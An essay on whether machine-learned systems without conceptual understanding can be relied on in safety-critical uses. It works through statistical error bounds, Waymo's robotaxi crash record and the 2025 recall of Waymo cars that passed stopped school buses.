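# Whether statistical learning without conceptual understanding can support safety-critical reliance

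## What it means to rely on a system that learns from examples

Statistical learning, better known as machine learning, is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect examples of a task done correctly, choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and have a computer fit those numbers to the examples so that the function predicts well on new examples of the same kind. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence is built this way. Such systems drive taxis, read X-rays and forecast storms. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning a failure could injure or kill people or cause comparable damage.

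Developers improve systems that learn from examples largely by selecting data, finding errors and retraining. Nobody has shown that these systems understand the concepts their work involves, and engineers and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Some expect a system without understanding to fail as soon as it meets situations unlike its examples. Others point out that people have always depended on machines that understand nothing, and ask only for evidence that the machine works.

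### How developers train a system and correct it

To build a camera system that recognises traffic signs for a car, developers might gather 200,000 photographs (an invented figure) and have people label each one with the name of the sign. The recogniser is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns the brightness of the pixels into a score for each type of sign. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers in those operations, start out random, so its first scores are worthless. For each batch of photographs, the computer calculates a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, states that complex models have millions or billions of parameters and that training rarely brings the loss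 to zero.

No one tells the network that a stop sign is red or has eight sides. It learns to respond to those features if they help lower the loss. It learns just as readily to respond to a shortcut, a clue that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere.

Everything therefore depends on the training distribution, the range and frequency of situations that the examples represent. Suppose the photographers did most of their work in winter. Few of their pictures show a sign half hidden by leaves, and a recogniser can score well overall while missing most of the signs that are. The developers' remedy is the correction loop:

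1. They filter the data, discarding blurred or wrongly labelled photographs. (A careless filter can cause the very fault in question, if someone throws out leafy signs as bad pictures.)
2. They train the recogniser on what remains.
3. They look for errors. A test car rolls through a junction in May, and an engineer who replays the recording finds a stop sign behind a maple branch.
4. They add examples or rules. The team might collect 3,000 photographs of signs behind foliage. It might also write a rule that the car stops wherever the map shows a stop sign, whatever the camera system reports.
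5. They retrain, check that the recogniser now reads leafy signs, and check that it still reads the others.

After one round of retraining with photographs of objects partly covered by leaves, the fault is rarer. Those photographs cannot show whether the recogniser has learned anything like the idea that an object continues behind whatever covers it. A more informative test would use coverings that the developers never added, such as snow, stickers or scaffolding.

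The National Academies consider this kind of loop a requirement for systems that work among the public, because new kinds of vehicles and obstacles will keep appearing. They also identify its weak point, which is that a person or a machine has to notice when something is new. An automatic novelty detector compares a new object with the network's internal representation of familiar ones, but the network learns only the features its training task required. If the object differs in a way that never varied in the training data, the detector may miss it.

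### What a test can guarantee

Before training, careful developers set some photographs aside. The recogniser's measured error is the share of these held-out photographs that it gets wrong once trained. Its true error is the share it would get wrong over an endless supply of photographs from the same source. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a large gap between the two is improbable if the held-out photographs are a random sample and had no influence on the choice of recogniser.

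A standard version of this result follows from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Score each held-out example 1 if the recogniser errs and 0 if it does not. For n independent examples, the probability that the average score falls below the true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting that probability equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

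true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, whose square root is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If the recogniser misreads 200 of the 10,000 photographs, an error of 2%, its developers can state with 95% confidence that its true error is no higher than about 3.2%.

The derivation does not depend on signs, leaves or how the recogniser works, so the same bound would hold for a human inspector or a coin toss. This is the strongest general argument that reliability does not require conceptual understanding, because it justifies a bound on error without anyone, or anything, understanding how the answers are produced.

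This upper limit on the error rate is not very low by the standards of safety work, however. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. If the recogniser makes no mistakes on n test photographs, a tighter calculation puts its true error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.03% for 10,000 photographs. Supporting an error rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion independent examples without a mistake.

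The guarantee also has conditions, and correcting the system's errors makes one of them harder to meet. Grote and colleagues stress that developers can use a test set only once. As soon as the team studies its 200 errors and adds similar photographs to the training data, the old test set no longer counts as held out, and the team needs new photographs to get a new guarantee.

The more serious condition is that use must resemble the test. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 held-out photographs showed leaf-covered signs, and that the recogniser missed 60 of those along with 140 of the other 9,900. Its measured error is still 2%. On a road where leaves cover one sign in five, the expected error becomes 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 1.4%, or roughly 13%, about four times the supposed ceiling. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply on this road because its premise is false there. Engineers use the term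 "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training distribution. The developers could calculate a separate bound for leaf-covered signs, but tests tend to include few examples of rare situations, and with only 100 photographs the margin would be 12 percentage points.

A small change in conditions can make a learned system perform much worse. The National Academies cite a racing drone whose controller had learned by trial and error. It beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a modest change to the track, human pilots beat it easily. Grote and colleagues say that statistical learning theory offers no guarantees for such cases, and that researchers have to find out by experiment how well performance holds up.

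### Understanding, transparency and reliability

Conceptual understanding would be one reason to expect a system to perform well outside the tested conditions. To avoid arguments about consciousness, the term is used here for three abilities that an outsider can test: recognising a thing in unfamiliar forms, inferring what follows from its presence, and telling when the concept does not apply. A driver with the concept of a stop sign recognises one that is bent, faded or covered in ivy. The driver can also see the back of an octagonal sign at a side road and infer that traffic from that road ought to stop. And the driver ignores a stop sign lying in the back of a maintenance truck. These abilities come in degrees, and a system could have one without the others.

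How well a system understands its task is different from how well people understand the system, though the two are easy to confuse. The National Academies observe that engineers can tell that a large network extracts useful features from an image but struggle to say exactly what those features are, and so cannot find gaps by inspection. This limit on human knowledge does not settle whether the network has the three abilities.

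Reliability is distinct from both having concepts and being explainable. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) describes it as a system's capacity to perform its intended function without failure, which engineers usually model as a probability over time. A clockwork timer is reliable and its maker understands every cog, but it has no concept of an hour. An experienced doctor may understand a disease thoroughly, yet be unable to say how she spotted it and become unreliable after thirty hours awake. Evidence of one of these properties is therefore weak evidence of the others. For example, a network's low error rate does not show that it has a concept, and explaining its output does not make errors less frequent.

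### Reliance and trust

Reliance is something people do, as distinct from reliability, which is a property of the system. Ferrario adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which relying on something to behave in a certain way means acting on the supposition that it will. In this sense, people rely on microwave ovens and on the tide. They can rely on the tide without attributing motives to it or even holding a settled belief that it will come in. In safety-critical work, the important form of reliance is the narrower one of acting on a system's output without checking each case. A driver who reads a book while the car steers relies on the system more, in this sense, than one who watches the road.

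Most philosophical accounts hold that trust involves more than reliance. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) notes that a person who trusts is usually said to have confidence in the other party, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. On the accounts that Ryan takes to describe real trust, the person also expects the other party to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation, and may feel betrayed. An AI system can meet the first three conditions, but it has no goodwill and cannot be held responsible for what it does. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it, and warns that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

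Ferrario keeps the word "trust" but uses it to describe how efficient a person's reliance is. The less monitoring appropriate reliance needs, the more trust it contains. The disagreement is partly verbal and makes little difference to safety. Both authors allow that people can rely on a machine that has no motives, so the practical question is how much reliability a given use requires and what evidence would establish it.

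### Cummings's case for top-down reasoning

If reliance needs only reliability, a lack of understanding matters only insofar as it makes systems fail. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) argues that it does make them fail. The paper starts from cognitive science's distinction between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensory input, and top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what the senses miss. A driver on a snowy road sees fragments of a lane line (bottom-up) and infers where the rest runs (top-down), without having studied thousands of snowy roads.

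Cummings combined this distinction with a hierarchy of behaviour that extends earlier work by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Uncertainty increases at each level, and so does the need for top-down reasoning.

| Level | What it involves | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Automatic control, acquired through practice | Keeping the car between lane lines |
| Rule | Selecting and following a stored procedure | Detecting a stop sign, slowing down and stopping |
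| Knowledge | Using a mental model to form a plan | Realising that a sign half covered by vegetation is a stop sign |
| Expertise | Judgement where no clear rules apply | Resolving several conflicting signs |

Cummings argued that machine learning performs well at the level of skill when sensors are good and uncertainty is low, and that hand-written rules can cover much of the second level. She thought neither approach could manage the upper levels, and she doubted that combining them would help. Some engineers respond to the hidden stop sign by calling for more examples. Cummings called this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" because every new sensor or condition creates another problem to fix. She concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight, though she saw room for limited uses, such as slow shuttles in protected environments.

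Much of her evidence is dated. The driving failures she cites, including those involving hidden signs, snow-covered lane markings, low sun and faded paint, come from reports of 2016 to 2019. So do the fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and an Uber test car, and the evidence that learning algorithms could neither recognise nor create visual illusions. These examples cannot show how current systems perform. Her judgement that self-driving cars had reached only the stage of a prototype demonstration also dates from those years. Her structural point about the correction loop is less dated. Adding examples deals with the conditions that somebody thought to add, and no one has a complete list of conditions.

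Even on the old evidence, these failures may not show that a kind of reasoning is missing. Her levels sort situations by uncertainty but don't identify the mechanism needed to handle them. A recogniser trained on enough half-hidden signs might pass her knowledge-level test by the same method that failed it before. Statistical learning can also fill in gaps. The National Academies describe networks that learn by predicting a deleted part of an image from the rest, which seems at least somewhat like completing a lane line under snow, and researchers have since found other evidence that trained models form concepts. Her remedy also has a difficulty, because a human was already supposed to be supervising in the fatal crashes she cites, and by her own account inattention was part of the cause.

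### Why safety engineering and machine learning fit badly

The National Academies report raises a similar worry without relying on any theory of reasoning. Safety engineers define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe when its risk falls below a level that society will tolerate. This approach can achieve very low risk. According to the National Academies, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was such that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

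Engineers justify relying on a safety-critical system by listing hazards, writing a specification (an exact statement of what the system must and must not do), designing to it, and then verifying each part against it. Machine learning disrupts this process at the specification step, because nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what it is for a picture to contain a stop sign. According to the National Academies, a learned component's training examples are its specification. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can photograph every combination of sign, weather, angle and obstruction. Developers therefore have to assume that an input between two familiar ones will produce an answer sensibly between theirs.

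Training lowers average loss, and often the easiest way to do that is to accept more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones, whereas safety engineers worry most about the rare case that kills someone. To guard against such cases, they usually restrict a system to an operating domain, the places, weather and other conditions in which it is allowed to operate. But a car allowed to drive only in clear weather has to detect fog, and if it uses a learned component to do so, that component will make mistakes too. Small, deliberate changes to an image can also cause large errors. And engineers cannot check some of the assumptions behind their tests before deployment, in particular that the new situations they have tested are representative of those the system will encounter.

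One of the report's arguments is weaker than it looks. The committee compares a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards make possible for critical subsystems, and concludes that statistical learning alone can hardly close the gap. The gap is real, but its size can't be calculated from these two figures, because the first is the share of photographs labelled wrongly, while rates of the second kind are normally given as dangerous failures per hour of operation. A car approaching a sign takes many pictures of it, so one misreading may do no harm. But a branch that hides the sign in one picture will probably hide it in the next, so the errors do not simply average out.

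The National Academies committee does not rule out learned components in safety-critical systems. It recommends setting separate accuracy targets for different scenarios, so that developers cannot use good results in common situations to offset failures in rare, dangerous ones. It also wants components to report their uncertainty, so that a car can slow down when it cannot identify the object ahead.

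### Guarantees, and where a failure lies

Carchidi (2026) builds on the committee's work in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report from the New Lines Institute in Washington. He sets aside the question of understanding and considers it a distraction to ask whether a system is "intelligent" or capable of "reasoning". A safety-critical use requires guarantees of both accuracy for the intended purpose and consistency, so that the same input yields the same output. As evidence that capable models lack consistency, Carchidi cites an experiment in which researchers changed only the character separating the sample questions in a prompt. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, varied by as much as 45.6 percentage points. His language-model evidence comes from models from 2022 to 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between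 a high score and a guarantee does not depend on it.

Carchidi's definition of consistency is probably too weak. A sign recogniser with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer to the same photograph every time, even when the answer is wrong, and a moving camera almost never takes the same photograph twice. A driver needs the system to behave stably when inputs differ in ways that should not matter, which is close to recognising a thing when it looks unfamiliar. Carchidi is right that we can measure performance under known conditions without first settling what reasoning is. But relying on a system in conditions that no test has sampled requires some other support. That support could be conceptual understanding, but it could also be a mathematical proof, a strict operating domain or an independent check on the output.

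Any safety assessment has to consider the whole system, because deployed systems are rarely learned from end to end. The National Academies describe a typical self-driving design in which eight vision components feed modules that combine their outputs, plan a path and control the vehicle. Engineers may build the planning and control modules by learning, by conventional methods or by both. People fill some of the gaps. Carchidi notes that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has remote staff who assist its cars and pays passers-by to close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of its cars stopped in the street at dead traffic lights, and the number of cars needing help at once appears to have overwhelmed the remote staff.

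A system that learns from examples can fail because of parts that were not learned. The learned part was clearly involved when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to the National Academies, the car's perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. By contrast, in Las Vegas in 2017, a driverless shuttle and a lorry collided while the lorry was slowly backing up and its driver expected the shuttle to give way. Cummings cites the case as an example of missing top-down reasoning, but she also records that the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse. More training photographs would not have fixed either problem.

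## What a robotaxi crash record can prove

Waymo provides the largest body of evidence about a machine that learned much of its driving from examples. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These were still the latest figures in late November 2026.

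A robotaxi crash record describes the whole service, including its maps, hand-written rules and remote staff, so it cannot show whether any learned component has a concept of a pedestrian. It is evidence about whether people can rely on the service without answering that question.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo computes the comparison itself. It starts from the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and requests the police report for any that may be serious. A crash counts as "serious injury or worse" if the police recorded anyone involved, inside or outside the robotaxi, as killed or incapacitated, regardless of who was at fault.

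The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of total miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a 2025 journal article by Waymo's researchers, describes the method. The researchers keep only the vehicle types, road types and locations that match the robotaxis' driving, and weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A typical police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with a benchmark of crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. The benchmark for serious injury or worse is 0.21 crashed vehicles per million miles.

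The comparison leaves out freeways. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi, because police data do not list untouched vehicles either. This treats robotaxis and human drivers consistently, but it omits some crashes that a robotaxi helped to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 crash that the comparison excludes on both grounds. A routing error sent a robotaxi onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

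Another choice biases the comparison against Waymo. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, and the company corrects its benchmark for this when counting crashes with injuries of any severity (using an estimate that 32% go unreported), but not when counting serious-injury crashes. But the benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive, which is a lower standard than careful driving.

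Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study is not wholly independent, because its mileage figures came from Waymo, the only company that publishes them. Empty cars also reduce injuries without any improvement in driving, and the researchers note that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody aboard.

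For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 crashes with any injury per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive, while the IIHS averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes therefore depends heavily on its benchmark. The IIHS figures imply a reduction of about 76%.

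### What three crashes can establish

Waymo's web page rounds its serious-injury rate to 0.01 per million miles, but the number of crashes can be calculated from its other figures. A 94.82% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes means that about 58 would have been expected and 3 occurred. The percentages for individual cities imply the same total, with two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere. Waymo's earlier releases also imply three crashes each. They reported a 92% reduction, or 35 fewer crashes, for the period to December 2025, and a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer, for the period to March 2026.

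Three is a small number, and chance alone could have made it two or six. The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing k events when the average is μ equals e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. An exact 95% interval runs between two values of μ. At the upper one, a count as low as 3 would have a probability of only 2.5%:

e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, which gives μ = 8.77

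At the lower one, a count as high as 3 would be equally improbable:

1 − e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, which gives μ = 0.62

Dividing these by 271.3 gives rates of 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. The benchmark of 0.21 is more than six times the upper limit. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%.

This result holds up under fairly large errors. Even a benchmark five times too high, which is about the size of the disagreement over San Francisco, would not quite account for it. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until the police report arrives. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal report of one crash that might be added. In Scottsdale in June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver was seriously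 hurt. But even if the true count were ten, the upper limit would be 18.4 crashes, less than a third of the 58 expected.

### Deaths and the rule of three

The category "serious injury or worse" combines deaths with serious injuries, so a system could do well on the total while doing badly on deaths. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

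We can calculate how many miles such a claim needs. If the chance of a failure in each mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = ln 20, or 2.996. At any failure rate above about 3/n, there would therefore be a more than 95% chance of at least one failure in n miles. Statisticians call this 95% limit the rule of three.

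Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a test fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Showing an improvement takes far more driving. If robotaxis were really 20% safer than people, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety by test driving before putting them on sale.

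Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach the first of those thresholds, but they include a death. *Data*, a newspaper report on the company's record in Phoenix, found it among the crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a robotaxi, fell into the road and was struck by a car that did not stop. With one death in the record, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74 and the distance required rises to 435 million miles. The death counts regardless of who was at fault, because the human figure includes blameless drivers too.

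Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers all American roads, but the IIHS study provides a closer one. It counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the cities where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, roughly twice Kalra and Paddock's rate, partly because it counts every vehicle involved rather than every death. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If six is the right expectation, the probability of seeing one or none is 1.7%, and the probability of seeing two or fewer is 6.2%, so a single further crash would decide whether the result passes the usual 5% test. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash up to the end of 2024, but neither count covers the first five months of 2025. The record is therefore close to the threshold for supporting a claim that these cars are involved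 in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. It cannot show how many fewer, because with exactly one such crash, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 7% to more than 99%.

### The target used in aviation

The customary target for failures that would bring down an airliner is no more than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours of operation without a failure. Flying continuously, one aircraft would take 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 aircraft would take 34 years. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's entire record amounts to about 11 million hours, less than 0.5% of the requirement.

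In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli described how hard it is to test software for extremely low failure rates. Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem through redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both should fail together only about once in ten billion hours, and each program is easy enough to test on its own. Butler and Finelli replied that independence is an assumption, that separately written programs had failed on the same inputs in experiments, and that measuring how often two programs fail together takes as much testing as measuring a single very reliable one. The same doubt about independence applies to two neural networks trained on similar roads.

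Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor has no initial view about the failure rate, treats all values as equally likely, and then sees the system run for t hours without a failure, the probability that it will survive another t hours is one half. So a thousand failure-free hours support even odds of another thousand, but they are very weak evidence that the system will survive a billion. Any stronger claim needs evidence from outside the test.

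Robotaxis have an easier case to prove, mainly because human driving is far less safe than aviation standards require. At 25 miles per hour, the human-driver death rate in Kalra and Paddock is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the aviation target. Road testing can come close to showing that a machine is safer than human drivers, but it can't show that the machine is as safe as an airliner.

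### When the roads or the software change

Each of these calculations treats the miles as repeated trials of one unchanging system on an unchanging mix of roads. Waymo's miles do not fit that assumption, since the company has kept expanding to new places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo acknowledges that none of its current cities gets much snow. The benchmark excludes freeway driving, and Waymo suspended its freeway service in May 2026. Teoh and colleagues warn that their own result may not apply to new cities or to other companies.

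The software changes too. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. The pooled figure compares the service's past crashes with those of human drivers, but a passenger today relies on the current release. Waymo addresses that separately, through tests that each release must pass and a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

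If a sceptic gave no credit to earlier releases, a new release's safety would have to be shown from its own miles alone. The company's totals rose by about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, which gives a rough idea of how long that would take if the whole fleet ran the new release.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes no more frequent than Waymo's human benchmark, if none occur | 14 million | 25 days |
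| Fatal crashes no more frequent than the IIHS human rate, if none occur | 136 million | 8 months |
| Deaths no more frequent than Kalra and Paddock's human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 16 months |
| Deaths 20% less frequent than that rate | 11 billion | About 55 years |

A large fleet can therefore recheck its serious-injury rate quickly, which Kalra and Paddock's 100 test cars could never have done. The public bears the risk during the recheck. A company that replaces its software more often than every eight months will never have a direct result about fatal crashes for any one version.

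The Poisson model also assumes that failures are independent. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software, so one unusual event can make many of them fail at once, as the power cut in San Francisco did. Suppose a fleet's true rate averages three crashes over some distance. If crashes happen one at a time, the probability of a clean record over that distance is 5%. If they happen in batches of ten, the average number of batches is 0.3, and the probability of a clean record is 74%. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence against that crash rate when crashes come in batches.

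*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much confidence an assessor should have when the tests may be linked in this way, using self-driving cars as an example. Surprisingly, it finds that observing some failures can allow confidence in a bound on the failure rate to keep growing towards certainty. A likely explanation is that we would expect a perfect record from a reliable system, but also from a long series of tests that all amount to the same test. A few scattered failures make the second possibility less plausible.

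### Carrying confidence from one version to the next

Few engineers would discard 271 million miles of data because of a software update, but it is hard to decide how much the old miles should count. Bayesian inference offers an explicit way to decide. An assessor states how probable different failure rates seemed before seeing the record (the prior), then reweights each rate by how well it predicts the record.

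An assessor who picks a convenient prior can reach almost any conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops conservative Bayesian inference, which limits this risk, as an alternative to the classical method in RAND's study. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and that the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

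Take a simple case. An assessor wants to show that the death rate per mile is no higher than b, and already believes with probability θ that it is no higher than some much lower value, ε. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at ε itself and the remaining probability just above b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death,

confidence ≥ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)]

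Let b be Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a tenth of that. An assessor who starts 90% confident reaches 95% after 76 million miles. One who starts at 50% needs 300 million, which is more than the classical method requires. The reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior, so the assessor has to justify that prior.

Past operation is one possible source of evidence for safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two ways to use it. In "confidence bootstrapping", a company deploys a few cars, calculates a lower bound on the chance that they will operate without failure for a limited period, and deploys more as safe operation raises the bound. In the other method, the company uses safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming that the change was an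 improvement.

Applying an old version's crash record to a new version depends mostly on the assumption that the new one is no worse. Retraining to correct one fault can introduce another, so an assessor who says that the new version is probably no worse is making a claim about how well its developers checked for new faults, which the miles driven by the old version cannot confirm.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how strongly the assumption limits the result. In its example, a vehicle moves to a setting where 9% of scenarios are adverse, down from 14%. The assessor begins with 80% confidence in the system and gives a weight of 0.9 to the belief that it does no worse in the new setting. With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new setting and no scenarios from the old one, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises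 it to about 89.9%, but more old evidence beyond that barely helps, because the remaining doubt is about whether that evidence still applies.

A prior can also rest on how engineers built the system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) says that claims of very high reliability need very strong prior beliefs, and that a learned driving system probably cannot justify those beliefs on its own. It proposes pairing the learned system with a separate safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, can prevent accidents by itself, and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The paper presents this as only part of the solution.

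### What the average conceals

Even a perfectly measured average can hide large differences between situations. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction for rear-end crashes is only 48%, and these make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. The robotaxi is usually the vehicle that gets hit. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the robotaxi from behind in 48 of them. It judged that the robotaxis' own mistakes nearly always came from excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place.

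The evidence on cyclists is less settled. Waymo reports 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists. The IIHS study, which used an earlier period and counted any collision worth reporting to the police, found three crashes with cyclists and a rate 19% above that of human drivers. Its confidence interval ran from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than that of human drivers.

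The problem is worse for rare situations. If a situation took up one mile in every 10,000, and the robotaxi had serious crashes in it at a hundred times the average human rate, Waymo's record would contain about 27,000 such miles and an expected 0.6 or so serious crashes. More likely than not there would have been none, and the reported reduction would still be 95%. Some dangerous behaviour never enters a crash record. Waymo's cars had trouble with floodwater, freeway construction zones and stopped school buses during the period these figures cover, and a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child adds to the total of safe miles.

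## Correcting robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, its driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop sign. State laws generally require other drivers to wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the sign. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past buses displaying these signals. No published account describes a collision. The incidents are unusually well documented because a company that recalls its software in the United States must tell the federal regulator what the defect was and how and when it fixed it.

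### The fault in the August 2025 release

The federal investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the investigation, describes a robotaxi coming out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped bus. The robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the incident an "edge case", a rare situation at the margin of what a system can handle. Because the fleet drives about two million miles a week, NHTSA's staff thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

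Waymo explained the fault in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its robotaxis have a feature that stops them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Waymo says the feature caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the robotaxis predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, a robotaxi that was slowing down or waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo does not say whether its engineers trained the new prediction method on examples or wrote it by hand.

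The engineers found the conflict fairly quickly. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the behaviour and wrote a correction. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send it out without waiting for the next scheduled release. The correction went out in stages from 5 November and reached every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

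On 2 December, Waymo decided to issue a recall after a review that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated their software, so none had to go to a workshop. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. The corrected software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on over moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo also mentions "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses but does not describe them.

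On this account, no part of the car broke. The car slowed down or stopped for the bus, and the feature for letting buses through did what its designers intended. The new prediction method may even have been more accurate on average than the old one. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply research on industrial disasters to AI and stress that accidents can occur when no component has failed, because components interact in ways nobody planned. One of their examples is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Waymo's feature for priority vehicles had also worked acceptably, as far as anyone has said, until another part of the software changed.

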